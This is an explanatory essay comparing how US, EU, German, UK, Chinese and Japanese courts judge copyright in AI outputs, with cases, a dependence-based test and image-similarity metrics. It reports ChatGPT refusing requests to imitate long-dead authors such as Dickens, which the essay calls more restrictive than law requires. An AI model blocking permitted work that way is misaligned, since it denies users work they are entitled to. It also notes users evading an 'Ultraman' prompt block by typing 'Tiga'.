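In November 2023, the artists filed an amended complaint that added Runway as a defendant, which they said had helped to train Stable Diffusion. The complaint showed artists' works beside outputs that allegedly infringed them. For one pair, the artists said they had given Stable Diffusion a picture by the fantasy artist Gerald Brom as an input. That pair is therefore better evidence of what a user can do with an uploaded picture than of what the model retained from training.

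On 12 August 2024 Judge Orrick let more of the case continue. According to JIPEL, New York University's intellectual property journal, he accepted two theories as plausible. Under the first, the model is an infringing copy because it embodies the artists' works in changed form. Under the second, a company that distributes the model also distributes those works. Orrick noted that both theories depend on whether the AI systems contain the works in some form, and he left that question for a later stage.

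This conflicts less with *Kadrey* than it seems. Chhabria rejected the idea that a model is derivative because it learned from books. Orrick allowed the artists to try to prove that the model stores their pictures. The extraction experiments give that claim limited support, since Stable Diffusion returned near copies of only a few heavily duplicated pictures. Artists with famous pictures may therefore be able to prove storage when most artists can't, which could make the question difficult to decide in a class action.

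Orrick is due to consider that issue next year. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that he set the hearing for 29 September 2027, after two extensions in 2026, and has not set a trial date. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. The copyright claims continue against all four companies, and Midjourney also faces federal trademark claims.

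### Summaries of novels

In *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, part of a large group of cases in New York, the writers did have outputs to compare with their books. ChatGPT had summarized novels by George R. R. Martin, who wrote *A Game of Thrones*. According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the complaint also objected to outlines for possible sequels. OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to dismiss the claim over outputs, partly because the complaint did not quote or attach examples.

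Stein refused to dismiss the claim over ChatGPT's outputs in October 2025. IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs* reports that he accepted example summaries the writers had supplied with their opposition, and compared them with Martin's books using New York's more discerning observer test. He found that the summaries left out much of the detail, but that a reasonable jury could still find them substantially similar because they took the setting, plot and characters, which are protected expression. He added that the ordinary observer test would have given the same result. He did not decide whether the summaries were fair use.

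A summary can share almost no sentences with a novel and still take much of what the novelist invented, which is why the statutory definition of a derivative work includes abridgments and condensations. The result is different for news because nobody owns facts. Earlier in 2025 Stein had found that AI summaries of *New York Times* articles were not substantially similar to them. The summaries repeated facts and differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

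Stein also wrote that the summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of Martin's original. This is less convincing, because a few paragraphs of plot summary feel nothing like an eight-hundred-page novel, but the plot and characters are enough to support the ruling.

Another New York judge gave style more weight. News publishers sued the AI company Cohere over close paraphrases and summaries that the publishers said could replace their articles. According to Naraghi, in *Courts Decline to Short-Circuit AI Copyright Claims*, the court held that a publisher can plausibly allege substantial similarity if the output closely tracks an article's phrasing, structure and stylistic choices. Here too, the style was that of a particular text, and the publishers could point to matching sentences in an article and an output.

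The picture that corresponds most closely to a plot summary is one that keeps an artist's invented figures and situation but redraws everything. Picture B is close to that. Stein's ruling gives Lind some help, because it shows that a court can find substantial similarity when the outward form is completely different. But Martin has hundreds of named characters and years of invented events for a summary to repeat. Lind has one woman, a raincoat and a birdcage. (The film studios suing Midjourney over famous characters have much more to point to.)

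### What the complaint has to show

US judges continued to require substantial similarity in 2026. *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* (Whitford, 2026) calls this a welcome trend for AI companies, partly because infringing outputs could weaken their argument that training is fair use. Santora's claim over the Sandra Brown covers failed to meet this requirement in July.

A judge may dismiss a claim that AI outputs are derivative works if the complaint lacks detail. Tony Justice, a truck driver who records country songs, sued the AI music companies Suno and Uncharted Labs, which makes Udio. In the Udio case, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed the claim over derivative outputs in May because the complaint lacked specific allegations, and gave Justice thirty days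 to add them.

The Suno complaint did better, although it did not identify any output that resembled Justice's own songs. It gave about 100 examples of outputs that copied or resembled other people's songs, and cited remarks by Suno's chief executive that the model could already replicate real artists' vocals and songs. In August Judge F. Dennis Saylor, in Massachusetts, found it plausible that the model had produced similar versions of the plaintiffs' songs too. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* quotes him as saying there is "no categorical requirement" to produce the derivative work so early in the case. To win, Justice will still need to find outputs that resemble his own songs.

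Suno argued that Justice could look for copies himself, because anyone can use its program. Saylor replied that what the plaintiffs can generate now is a separate question from what Suno may already have generated. This is sensible because companies replace their models and only they have full records of past outputs.

A visual artist could use the same approach, citing an image model's copies of other people's pictures to get her claim past the first stage. But the inference is weaker for an obscure artist than Saylor's ruling suggests. Models memorise some works far more readily than others, and the examples people find are likely to involve famous ones, so a hundred copied hits don't make it very likely that the model has also copied a little-known song.

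AI companies are defending themselves with the rule that copyright does not protect style. In October 2026 Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt asked a court to dismiss a suit by EVOX Productions over about 104,000 photographs of cars. PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports their argument that the outputs copy only a photographic "look". That argument will fail if EVOX can match an output to one of its photographs, down to the reflections on the bodywork, but the companies should win on this point if EVOX can show only that the outputs are clean, evenly lit pictures of cars.

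### Steinberg and the line between composition and style

Artists who want copyright to protect style would most like to cite *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, so it matters how much the film company took besides style. Columbia's art director owned a poster of Steinberg's *New Yorker* drawing and told the illustrator to use it as a reference for the poster of *Moscow on the Hudson*, a 1984 comedy about a Russian musician who defects in New York. Steinberg's drawing looks west towards the Pacific, while the film poster looks east towards Moscow.

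Judge Louis Stanton accepted that anyone may draw a city-dweller's self-centred map of the world, but he then compared the details of Steinberg's drawing and Columbia's film poster. Both look straight down a wide two-way cross street that meets two avenues before it reaches a river. Columbia said that this was the natural way to draw New York, but Stanton pointed out that most cross streets there are one-way. The water towers, the cars and the red sign above a parking lot in one picture could be mistaken for those in the other. Most tellingly, Steinberg had invented buildings that looked as if they belonged in Manhattan, and their windows and ornaments appear on the poster, sometimes in different places.

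Stanton also found that the poster copied Steinberg's sketchy, whimsical style and counted this in Steinberg's favour. But Steinberg would still have had a strong claim if the illustrator had painted the same street and the same invented buildings in a slick, photographic style. If the illustrator had instead kept the spidery line and the band of blue wash but drawn a Moscow courtyard from ground level, Steinberg could have complained about little beyond the style.

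In *Steinberg*, then, the shared style strengthened a case that already involved a copied composition. Lind could cite the decision for picture B, which keeps her figure, raincoat and birdcage. A New York judge who followed Stanton could find that the comma-shaped strokes and the violet and ochre were also copied from the same painting.

The line is still hard to apply to artists whose style includes how they compose a picture. If a photographer always puts one small figure at the bottom of an enormous wall, an imitator will repeat the layout as well as the mood. If she can show the resemblance only by pointing to a dozen pictures that share the same quality, she is describing her style.

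### The case for protecting style, and against it

Defenders of the present rule can say that it has worked for human imitators, but its critics answer that machines have changed the conditions it relied on. Painting like Lind once took talent and years of practice, and an imitator could then finish only a few canvases a month. With a small file trained on her work, anyone can now make hundreds of passable imitations in an afternoon. Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, summarise the critics' case in terms of scale, accuracy and substitution. In many creative fields customers pay mainly for the style. A publisher that wants a cover with Lind's mood, for example, doesn't particularly need it to show a ferry. A close imitation can therefore take an artist's customers without copying any one work.

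The main argument against protecting style is that later artists need the same freedom that earlier ones had. Lind learned her strokes by looking at other people's, and if style had been protected, an earlier painter or his heirs could have sued her. A right in style would cover pictures that its owner never made and perhaps never thought of. It would also be hard to define. If comma-shaped strokes in violet and ochre belonged to Lind, someone would have to decide whether the same strokes in green and ochre did too.

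A style right meant to protect artists might not belong to them. If the company that owned Gilbert's first picture of cardinals had also owned his style, he might have had to stop painting birds in the only way he knew. Illustrators and animators often assign their copyrights to employers, who could restrict them in the same way if they owned the style rights too.

Lawmakers could restrict only machines from imitating a style. That would leave human painters alone, but a style would still be difficult to define, and many artists now use AI for part of their work.

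In July 2026 ChatGPT began to decline requests to copy a named writer's "exact style" and offered broad features of the writer's craft instead. On 15 July an audit found that it refused to imitate living authors but would still imitate dead ones, and by 27 July it was also refusing requests for Hemingway and Dickens (The Next Web, 2026). Dickens died in 1870 and anyone may now reprint his novels word for word, so no copyright in them can explain the refusal. Defenders of the present rule worry about this kind of refusal. A company that wants to avoid trouble will probably refuse more than any law would require, because it is easier to block a name than to judge an imitation.

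### Evidence of harm

The argument from substitution depends on facts about sales, and the lawsuits have so far produced few. Chhabria considered the issue in 2025, when *Kadrey v. Meta* returned to him on the question of whether training was fair use. He thought that large numbers of AI works could harm a market even if none of them copied anything, a theory that lawyers call market dilution. In the opinion, reproduced in Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he suggested that Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson might escape this harm, but that lesser-known biographies of Johnson would not, and that fewer people would then write them.

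This was reasoning rather than evidence. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case, but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* reports that the thirteen authors lost because they had not adequately shown how Meta's actions harmed them. Barceló (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, advises future plaintiffs to collect market evidence, particularly of indirect substitution and dilution.

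The American Dollar, an instrumental duo, said that its licensing revenue had been "nearly eliminated" since Suno launched. But Music Business Worldwide's *Jamendo drops its copyright infringement lawsuit against Suno* reports that the duo's case ended in a permanent dismissal, so no court will test the claim in that case. Even if the claim is accurate, the duo may have lost the revenue to generic background music that didn't imitate any particular artist.

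An artist might lose work because a model can imitate her style, or because it can produce competent pictures for almost nothing. A legal right over style would help only with the first problem, and the case for one lacks evidence that imitation causes the losses. Getting that evidence would require comparing artists whose names people often put in prompts with similar artists whose names they don't, to see whether the first group lost more commissions. A general fall in illustrators' income would not show that imitation was the cause.

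Lawyers also disagree about whether competition from new, non-infringing works in the same genre should count as copyright harm. *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, argues that counting it would be unconstitutional. The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed this theory of harm, known as dilution, while conceding that it was "uncharted territory". Law360 still described the theory as unsettled in September 2026.

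### A test based on dependence

The economists Liang and Lu propose a different test, under which an output would infringe an existing work if a model could not have generated it without that work in its training data. The test doesn't depend on whether the two look alike, so in principle it could cover an imitation of style.

They treat each work as a point in a space of possible works. A generator, g, takes a collection of works, C, and returns everything it could make from them. For a particular work c, the outputs that infringe it are

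v(c, C) = g(C) \ g(C \ {c})

The backslash means "without", so the formula gives everything the generator can make from the full collection except what it could still make without c. An output is permissible if it infringes no work in the collection.

Suppose a model can only blend paintings, and the paintings differ only in how abstract they are, from 0 (completely realistic) to 1 (completely abstract). The training data contains four paintings, at 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.

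| Painting removed | What the model can still make |
|---|---|
| None | Everything from 0 to 1 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | Everything from 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | Everything from 0 to 1 |
| 1 | Everything from 0 to 0.9 |

Outputs between 0.1 and 0.9 do not depend on any one painting, so 80% of the range is permissible. The painter at 0 can object to outputs below 0.1, the painter at 1 can object to outputs above 0.9, and the other two painters cannot object to any output.

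The main result is that the permissible share approaches 100% as the collection grows, provided that extreme works are rare enough (the statistical term is light tails) and turn up in every direction. This assumes that the model can blend works and that new works arrive at random. Human height is similar in that the tallest of a million people is only slightly taller than the second tallest, so removing that person barely changes the range. With wealth, however, the richest person may own far more than the next. If artistic innovation is like wealth, some works will always lie far beyond the rest, and a share of the outputs can continue to depend on them however large the collection becomes.

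Dai and Gifford's measurements fit the first case better, because individual pictures had less influence as the training sets grew. But Dai and Gifford measured how much an output changed, not whether a model could have made it at all.

The test has serious problems as a rule for courts. In the example, it would let a model reproduce the painting at 0.1 exactly without infringing, because the model could have reached the same point by blending the painting's neighbours. Copyright law excuses independent creation, but it does not excuse someone who copied a picture they could have created independently. Liang and Lu acknowledge that a close likeness can pass their test, and they offer the test as a complement to substantial similarity, not a replacement.

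Imitations also weaken the original artist's claim. Suppose someone generates a picture at 0.05, which infringes the painting at 0, and posts it online. If a developer adds that picture to the training data, the model can produce everything from 0.05 upwards without the original, and the painter loses half of her claim as a result of the infringement.

The result also depends on whether the test removes one work or a group. If the same artist painted both 0 and 0.1, and the test removes them together, the model can make only what lies between 0.9 and 1. Her claim grows from 10% of the range to 90%. Removing the group is the relevant test for style, since a style belongs to a body of work. The example supports the present rule by showing how much a right over style could cover.

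The test would also do little to protect the people Chhabria was worried about. It favours artists whose work resembles nothing else. Liang and Lu expect it to offer little to creators in mature markets where new works bring gradual change, possibly including genre fiction and commercial films. Chhabria expected lesser-known biographers to suffer, but they work in a crowded field, and theirs are the books a model could most easily be trained without. They may well need help with their incomes, but a right to their style would give them little, because most of what a model imitates in their work is common to the whole field.

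## How courts in Europe and Asia decide

Since December 2025, judges in the European Union have had to find particular creative elements of the earlier work in the later one. They can't decide a case on the total concept and feel of the two pictures, as an American jury can. In April 2026 a German court applied the EU method to an AI picture made from an uploaded photograph. British, Chinese and Japanese courts use other tests, but all of them leave ideas and general style free for anyone to use.

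### The EU's recognisability test

The Court of Justice of the European Union tells national courts how to interpret EU law, and they then decide the cases. In *Mio/konektra* it answered questions from two disputes about furniture. Asplund, a Swedish manufacturer, complained that the retailer Mio sold dining tables very similar to its own. USM, a Swiss company, accused the German online shop konektra of selling a system identical to its modular furniture.

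According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Copyright protection for utilitarian objects is subject to the same requirements* (2025), copyright covers a work that reflects its author's personality through free and creative choices. Choices dictated by technical constraints don't count. To find infringement, a court must decide whether creative elements of the protected work reappear recognisably in the later one. IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025) adds that judges can't presume a choice was creative and must identify the creative choices in the object itself.

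The overall visual impression of the two works is irrelevant. That comparison belongs to design law, a separate and shorter form of protection for the look of products. An AI output that looks very different from a painting overall can infringe because one corner repeats something the painter invented. Wolters Kluwer's *Author's own personality reflected in works of applied art?* explains that copying even a relatively minor part is enough if that part expresses the author's own creativity. Two pictures can also look alike because they share a subject, without the later one infringing.

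The degree of originality is irrelevant too. EU law therefore has no equivalent of thin protection in the United States. Suppose the only creative choice in a photograph of a white mug is a long shadow that crosses the table like the hand of a clock. A recognisable copy of that shadow could infringe even if the mug and the table have changed. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a plain photograph still contains very little for a copyist to take. (Germany also gives photographs that show no creativity at all a separate right, which lasts fifty years.)

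A defendant who actually created a similar work independently does not infringe, but an author does not lose protection just because someone else might have created something similar.

The Court did not say who has to recognise the copied elements. The law firm D Young & Co mentions an average observer and a professional designer as candidates. Rosati (2025), in *CJEU broadly follows AG and recognizability approach in Mio/konektra judgment*, points out that an interior designer, a layperson and an AI model trained on hundreds of thousands of furniture designs would each recognise different things in the same table. She expects "endless chaos" for litigants and courts, and thinks AI outputs will not make the problem easier. Wolters Kluwer objects that the Court borrowed the test from *Pelham*, a dispute about sampling a sound recording, because the law protects recordings for the producer's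 investment, whether or not they are original.

These are fair complaints, but American courts have not solved the problem either, because nobody knows exactly what an ordinary observer notices. A sensible solution would be to let experts identify the creative elements and then ask whether an attentive layperson can see them in the later picture. The recognisability condition also excludes a copy changed so much that nobody could recognise the original in it, much as the Ninth Circuit did in *See v. Durang*. Requiring the judge to name the elements also gives an appeal court something to check, which Judges Wardlaw and Johnstone found missing in the tattoo case.

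The method makes more work for the artist. Austria's supreme court, the OGH (2026), held in February that a claimant who submits photographs must also state which protected features appear where, because it isn't the judges' job to search the pictures for them. German judges are still fitting the test to their older case law. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* describes an early attempt in a dispute over the electric guitar.

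### The diving dog

A German photographer sells underwater portraits of dogs diving for toys. Fstoppers' *A German Court Says an AI Comic Made From a Dog Photo* describes the one that led to a lawsuit. The viewer sees little more than the dog's head and a red toy, because the framing is tight and the angle and shallow depth of field make the rest of the body almost disappear.

A former business partner, who runs a dog school, uploaded the photograph to an AI program, used image-to-image generation to make a new picture, and published it on his website. The new picture shows the whole dog in a flat cartoon style, with exaggerated paws, reaching for a toy under water. The photographer sent him a warning letter and then asked the Düsseldorf Regional Court for a preliminary injunction, a quick order to stop him from using the picture before any full trial.

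The Regional Court refused, treating the AI picture as a free adaptation. German law allows such adaptations when the new work differs enough from the one it draws on.

On 2 April 2026 the Düsseldorf Higher Regional Court upheld the refusal for a different reason (case I-20 W 2/26). heise online's *AI images in copyright law* explains that a picture can be a free adaptation only if it is itself a protected work, and the dog school's operator had not shown that his was. He therefore couldn't rely on the free-adaptation rule, but the photographer still had to prove that his picture reproduced something she owned.

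German courts used to settle that question by comparing the overall impression of the two works, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI and Copyright* (2026). The Düsseldorf judges followed *Mio/konektra* instead. They held that copyright in a photograph generally covers its composition, perspective and lighting, as well as how sharp or blurred the photographer makes each part through exposure and aperture. "The subject matter and motif are generally not eligible for protection," they wrote, as translated in Shkurka's *Copyright Protects Your Choices, Not Your Subject* (2026).

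They then looked for the photographer's choices in the cartoon. Her main artistic achievement was the interplay of sharpness and movement. D Young & Co's *AI output and copyright infringement* notes that the cartoon had none of this dynamic quality, which she had achieved through exposure and aperture. The perspective and the dog's anatomy also differed. The two pictures shared only the idea of a dog reaching for a red toy under water, and copyright does not protect ideas. The judges accepted that a viewer might recognise the same dog and setting, but that was not enough for infringement.

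Framing and light mattered more than the motif because the photographer had chosen them, whereas, on one legal reading reported by Fstoppers, she had merely come across the scene. She may have staged it, though, since she specialises in this kind of picture and a dog doesn't usually dive for a red toy unless somebody has thrown it in. Duhanic (2026), in *Copyright liability for AI-outputs*, discusses the case under the heading of staged photography. In New York, Judge Kaplan's reasoning in *Mannion* would let a photographer claim a scene she had arranged, but it probably wouldn't have saved this claim, because a toy thrown into water is a much slighter arrangement than Art Rogers's couple holding eight puppies.

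### Criticism of the ruling

The court held that the cartoon did not infringe and that it was not a protected work, and neither finding depends on the other. The two findings together alarmed some of the photography press, and PhotoWorkout (2026) complains that an AI program can now turn a protected photograph into a picture that nobody owns. But if the cartoon had kept the photographer's framing and blur, it would have infringed whether or not anyone owned it. And since the dog school owns no copyright in the cartoon, it can't use copyright to stop the photographer from publishing it too.

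Fstoppers makes a more practical complaint, that photographers have less protection than many of them assume, especially if their business depends on a repeatable concept. A counterargument is that broader protection would restrict other photographers. If the photographer in this case owned the motif, she could stop a rival from photographing another dog in a pool with another red toy. Jens Ferner, a German IT lawyer quoted by heise online, welcomes the decision as "the most precise higher court doctrine to date" on using photographs as input for AI.

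The court's list of protected elements has a weakness, because light, sharpness and depth of field disappear when a program turns a photograph into a flat drawing. If later judges treat the list as complete, anyone could avoid infringement by choosing a medium that can't show most of what is on it. The Second Circuit avoided this problem in *Rogers v. Koons* by looking mainly at how Rogers had posed the people and puppies, which survived the change from photograph to sculpture. The Düsseldorf list also includes composition, so a cartoon that kept the tight crop and the angle would be much riskier than this one.

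The outcome of a similar case could therefore depend on the user's settings. At a strength of 0.3, image-to-image generation would probably have kept the dog's head where the photographer put it, and the user might have lost. At 0.8, the program can generate an entirely new dog.

The ruling also leaves largely open whether the upload infringed copyright. Morgan Lewis describes the injunction as one against reproducing the AI picture, so the photographer was challenging the output. A claim over the uploaded file, like Alcon's against Tesla, would concern an exact copy, so the differences in the cartoon would not defeat it. The decision was also interim, and the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, could rule differently in another case.

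Rightsholders have done better in other German cases. Munich judges found infringing outputs in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, which concerned song lyrics. They did so again in a later case against Suno, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). In both cases, the outputs reproduced particular texts or compositions. A case about drawings was still pending in June 2026, when Morgan Lewis listed Penguin Random House's claim against OpenAI over the illustration of *Der kleine Drache Kokosnuss*, a children's book about a small dragon. Because an illustrator invented the dragon, it gives a court more to recognise than a photographed dog does.

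### "Substantial part" in the United Kingdom

The UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the copyright owner control over direct and indirect copying of the whole of a work "or any substantial part of it". Judges decide what is substantial by quality more than quantity, so a small but distinctive part of a picture can count as substantial.

The leading case on visual designs is *Designers Guild v. Russell Williams* (2000), about two fabrics with flowers scattered over stripes. The trial judge found that the defendant had copied. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that once a judge has identified the copied features, the judge must decide how important they are to the claimant's design, without asking again whether the two fabrics look alike overall. British law had moved away from overall impression 25 years before *Mio/konektra*, which does not bind British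 courts because the UK has left the EU.

A British photographer might have had a better chance than the German one. In *Temple Island Collections v. New English Teas* (2012), the claimant owned a picture of a bright red London bus crossing Westminster Bridge, with the Houses of Parliament in grey behind it and a blank white sky. A tea company that had already been in a dispute over the picture made its own version from new photographs. Judge Colin Birss found infringement, although the viewpoint and the bus were different. He thought the company had copied the arrangement and the striking contrast between red and grey.

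Critics of that decision say it comes close to protecting an idea. Shkurka, who writes about the dog case for British readers, thinks that English and German courts draw the same line. In *Martin v. Kogan* the Court of Appeal said that taking a sufficiently general idea does not infringe, and called this "a question of degree". That is accurate, but it doesn't help an artist predict how a court would decide her case. The bus picture had at least been deliberately edited in a way that nobody could mistake for the scene itself, and an AI user who copied such an effect from an uploaded image would be in a weak position.

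### Getty Images v. Stability AI

The UK's best-known AI case ended without a ruling on how "substantial part" applies to outputs. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London in January 2023, claiming that Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion on Getty's photographs and that some outputs reproduced substantial parts of them. Getty dropped both claims during the trial in 2025, so the judge did not rule on either.

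Stait, Gaspar and colleagues (2025), in *A win for AI developers?*, suggest four possible reasons why Getty dropped its claim over the outputs. By the start of the trial, Getty was relying on only 13 sample works, and that number fell further. The parties still disagreed about who owned the copyright in them. Stability AI had since blocked people from generating those pictures. The witnesses and experts gave the claim little support.

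Getty may have dropped the claim mainly because Stability AI blocked the prompts. SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* (2025) reports that Getty abandoned it after the block, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya says that Getty had in effect obtained the remedy it wanted. Blocking prompts can be a fairly cheap way for a developer to end a dispute over a few known outputs. It helps the artist less if people have already downloaded the model, because a block on the company's own service doesn't affect their copies.

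The case is poor evidence of how often Stable Diffusion copied Getty's photographs, because the 13 works were samples and no one tried to count the copies. The case also sets no precedent that near copies are lawful in Britain.

In *Getty Images -v- Stability AI* (4 November 2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith of the High Court of Justice ruled on Getty's remaining claims. Getty had argued that the Stable Diffusion model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. She held that an intangible thing can be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not one because it had never contained or stored Getty's pictures. Getty won only a very limited trade mark claim, over outputs that carried its watermarks.

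Getty appealed, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The lower court made no decision on outputs for the judges to review. Even if Getty wins, a British artist whose work is nearly copied by an AI will have to rely on the older cases about fabrics and buses.

### Ultraman in China

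Chinese courts have dealt directly with AI outputs, though in cases about a famous character, Ultraman, a superhero from a Japanese television series that began in 1966. A Shanghai company with the exclusive Chinese licence sued the operator of a website, called Tab in the judgment, whose chatbot could also make pictures. The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) held the operator liable for copyright infringement, possibly the first time any court had found the operator of a generative AI service directly liable.

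The court looked for access and substantial similarity, as an American court would. It presumed access because Ultraman is well known in China and anyone can watch the series on major streaming sites, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *China's first case on AIGC output infringement*. The operator produced no evidence to the contrary. The licensee did not have to prove what was in the training data, which would have been difficult because another company had supplied the image model. An illustrator with a few hundred followers could not expect the same presumption and would need other proof that the model was trained on her work.

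The judges then dealt with two kinds of output. Some pictures reproduced Ultraman in whole or in part. Others kept his original features and added new ones. In an example from Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), a request for "Ultraman with long hair" produced the same recognisable hero with hair on his head. The first kind infringed the right of reproduction and the second the right of adaptation. (Wolters Kluwer's account adds a third right, over making works available online, but King & Wood Mallesons and Barceló list only two.)

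The operator began blocking the word "Ultraman" after it learned of the lawsuit. Wolters Kluwer's *"Awaken, the warrior of light" What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* reports that users could still get the pictures by typing "Tiga", the name of one of the characters. The court ordered the operator to stop the infringement and awarded RMB 10,000, about €1,270, of the RMB 300,000 the licensee had sought. It refused to order the operator to delete Ultraman pictures from the training data because the operator had not trained the model.

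A second case, in Hangzhou, was about fine-tuning. Users of an AI platform had uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained small LoRA add-ons on them and shared the add-ons so that other people could generate the character. On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe. According to Hogan Lovells, the platform had made it easy to repeatedly produce images substantially similar to Ultraman, and had done so for commercial gain.

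Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China* reports that the platform had to remove the infringing images and models. The court refused to order it to delete everything connected with Ultraman, because people could still use the character lawfully for study, research or their own enjoyment. An appeal court upheld the judgment.

Both decisions show that changing a character's pose, setting or hair won't avoid infringement in China if the design remains. They are less useful to someone whose single painting an AI user has uploaded and restaged. Ultraman's helmet-like face, glowing eyes and patterned suit are recognisable from any angle, and the judges knew him from decades of television. Lind's woman with a birdcage appears in only one painting, and a court would first have to decide how much of her is expression rather than an idea.

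### Similarity and reliance in Japan

Japanese law requires similarity and reliance. Reliance means that the later work draws on the earlier one, which is much the same as copying in fact.

Japan's main authority on similarity is the Supreme Court's 2001 *Esashi Oiwake* decision. A writer who had published a book about Esashi, a northern fishing town with an annual folk-song contest, sued the broadcaster NHK over the narration of a television programme. The Court held that a new work is an adaptation only if people can directly perceive in it the essential features of the earlier work's expression. NHK won because the narration and the book shared only facts and an idea about the town. Under this rule, a shared subject or style isn't enough to make one picture an adaptation of another, but a shared arrangement may be.

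Japan's reliance requirement goes back to *One Rainy Night in Tokyo* (1978), a case about a Japanese popular song that resembled an older American one. The Supreme Court held that someone who did not know of an existing work, and had no opportunity to come across it, does not infringe by producing something similar, even if they were careless in not knowing of it.

An AI user may not know a work that the model was trained on. The 2024 guidance from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan*, addresses this problem more directly than any of the American cases. If the user knew the original and used the model to produce something like it, she relied on it. Uploading the picture for image-to-image generation is a clear example, and typing its title may be another. If she did not know the original but the developer had trained the model on it, a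 court would normally presume reliance, because the model had access to it. If she did not know the original and it was not in the training data, the likeness is a coincidence and she does not infringe.

The woman who typed "lighthouse in a storm, woodcut" and received a near copy of a print would therefore probably lose on the issue of reliance in Japan. This seems right, because the expression came from the print. The presumption also usefully puts the burden on the user, who can rebut it by showing that the print was not in the training data, although in practice she would need the developer's help.

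Under the guidance's one exception, a court may decline to find reliance if technical measures ensure that the model does not output the creative expression of its training works. The exception seems unlikely to help with a near copy, since the copy itself would be evidence that the measures had failed. It makes more sense for a loose resemblance, where similarity would be doubtful anyway.

The guidance does not bind judges, and a Japanese court could reject the presumption. A criminal case that drew attention in November 2025 concerns a different question, whether an AI picture has copyright of its own. Police in Chiba, near Tokyo, referred a man to prosecutors for allegedly copying a picture that somebody else had made with Stable Diffusion.

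### The same three pictures abroad

Picture A, which changes a few colours in Lind's painting *The Last Ferry* and adds two gulls, very probably infringes everywhere. It keeps the curling wake, the fog and the position of every large shape, and each system can count those as hers. Picture C uses only her brushwork and palette on a new subject, so it very probably doesn't infringe in any of these systems.

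Courts in the EU and California could decide differently on picture B, in which the woman with the red raincoat and the empty cage faces the viewer from the middle of the canvas. An EU judge would ignore the new viewpoint and ask whether the figure is an original element that viewers can recognise. That favours Lind more than California's extrinsic test does. The man would cite the diving dog case and argue that the woman is only a motif. Lind could answer that the photographer found a dog, while she invented the woman. If a judge accepts that answer, leaving out the ferry won't be a defence.

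| System | What the court compares | Near copy (A) | Restaged picture (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Protected expression, then often total concept and feel | Infringes | Doubtful, though better for Lind in New York |
| European Union | Creative elements that reappear recognisably | Infringes | Open, and turns on whether the figure is more than a motif |
| United Kingdom | Copied features, weighed by their importance to the original | Infringes | Open, with *Temple Island* on Lind's side |
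| China | Original expression, for substantial similarity | Infringes | Open, and stronger if the figure resembles a developed character |
| Japan | Essential features of expression that people directly perceive | Infringes | Open, and weaker if only the situation is shared |

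## Measuring similarity with software

Judges and jurors compare two pictures by looking at them. A program can compare them faster and return a score that is the same on every run. Researchers already use such scores to remove duplicates from training data and to look for memorised outputs. But each score measures one kind of likeness, not how much protected expression was copied into the later picture.

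### What the common scores compare

SSIM (structural similarity index) compares brightness, contrast and pattern at matching positions in two pictures, so merely shifting or cropping a copy can lower its score sharply. Identical pictures score 1, and the lowest possible score is −1. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) runs both pictures through a neural network and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. A lower LPIPS score means a closer likeness.

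Other programs turn each picture into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, and compare the lists. CLIP, a widely used program of this kind, learned from pictures paired with captions. It responds strongly to things a caption would mention, such as a woman, a ferry or a birdcage.

Copy-detection programs measure a narrower kind of similarity. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) introduced SSCD, which Meta built to recognise images that people upload again after altering them. They trained it to match pictures with versions they had cropped, blurred, rotated, recoloured, overlaid with text and emoji, or spliced with other pictures. They count two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional image, so two photographs of a statue from different sides are not copies.

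To measure style, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues trained a program in almost the opposite way (*Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, 2024). They kept alterations that leave a style intact, such as flips and rotations, and dropped blurring and colour changes, which would have taught the program to ignore texture and palette. They also used 511,921 pictures tagged with artists, movements and media. In a test on paintings by 1,119 artists, the program's closest match for a painting was by the same artist about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for CLIP and 36% for SSCD.

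After looking at generated pictures for 96 artists, the team suggested that a style score below 0.5 means the artist's style is absent and one above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present. But they define style to include composition and perspective, which can be part of a protected arrangement, so a high score doesn't prove that a picture copies only style.

### A near copy and a style match

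Programs usually compare two embeddings, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top line multiplies the matching entries and adds the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

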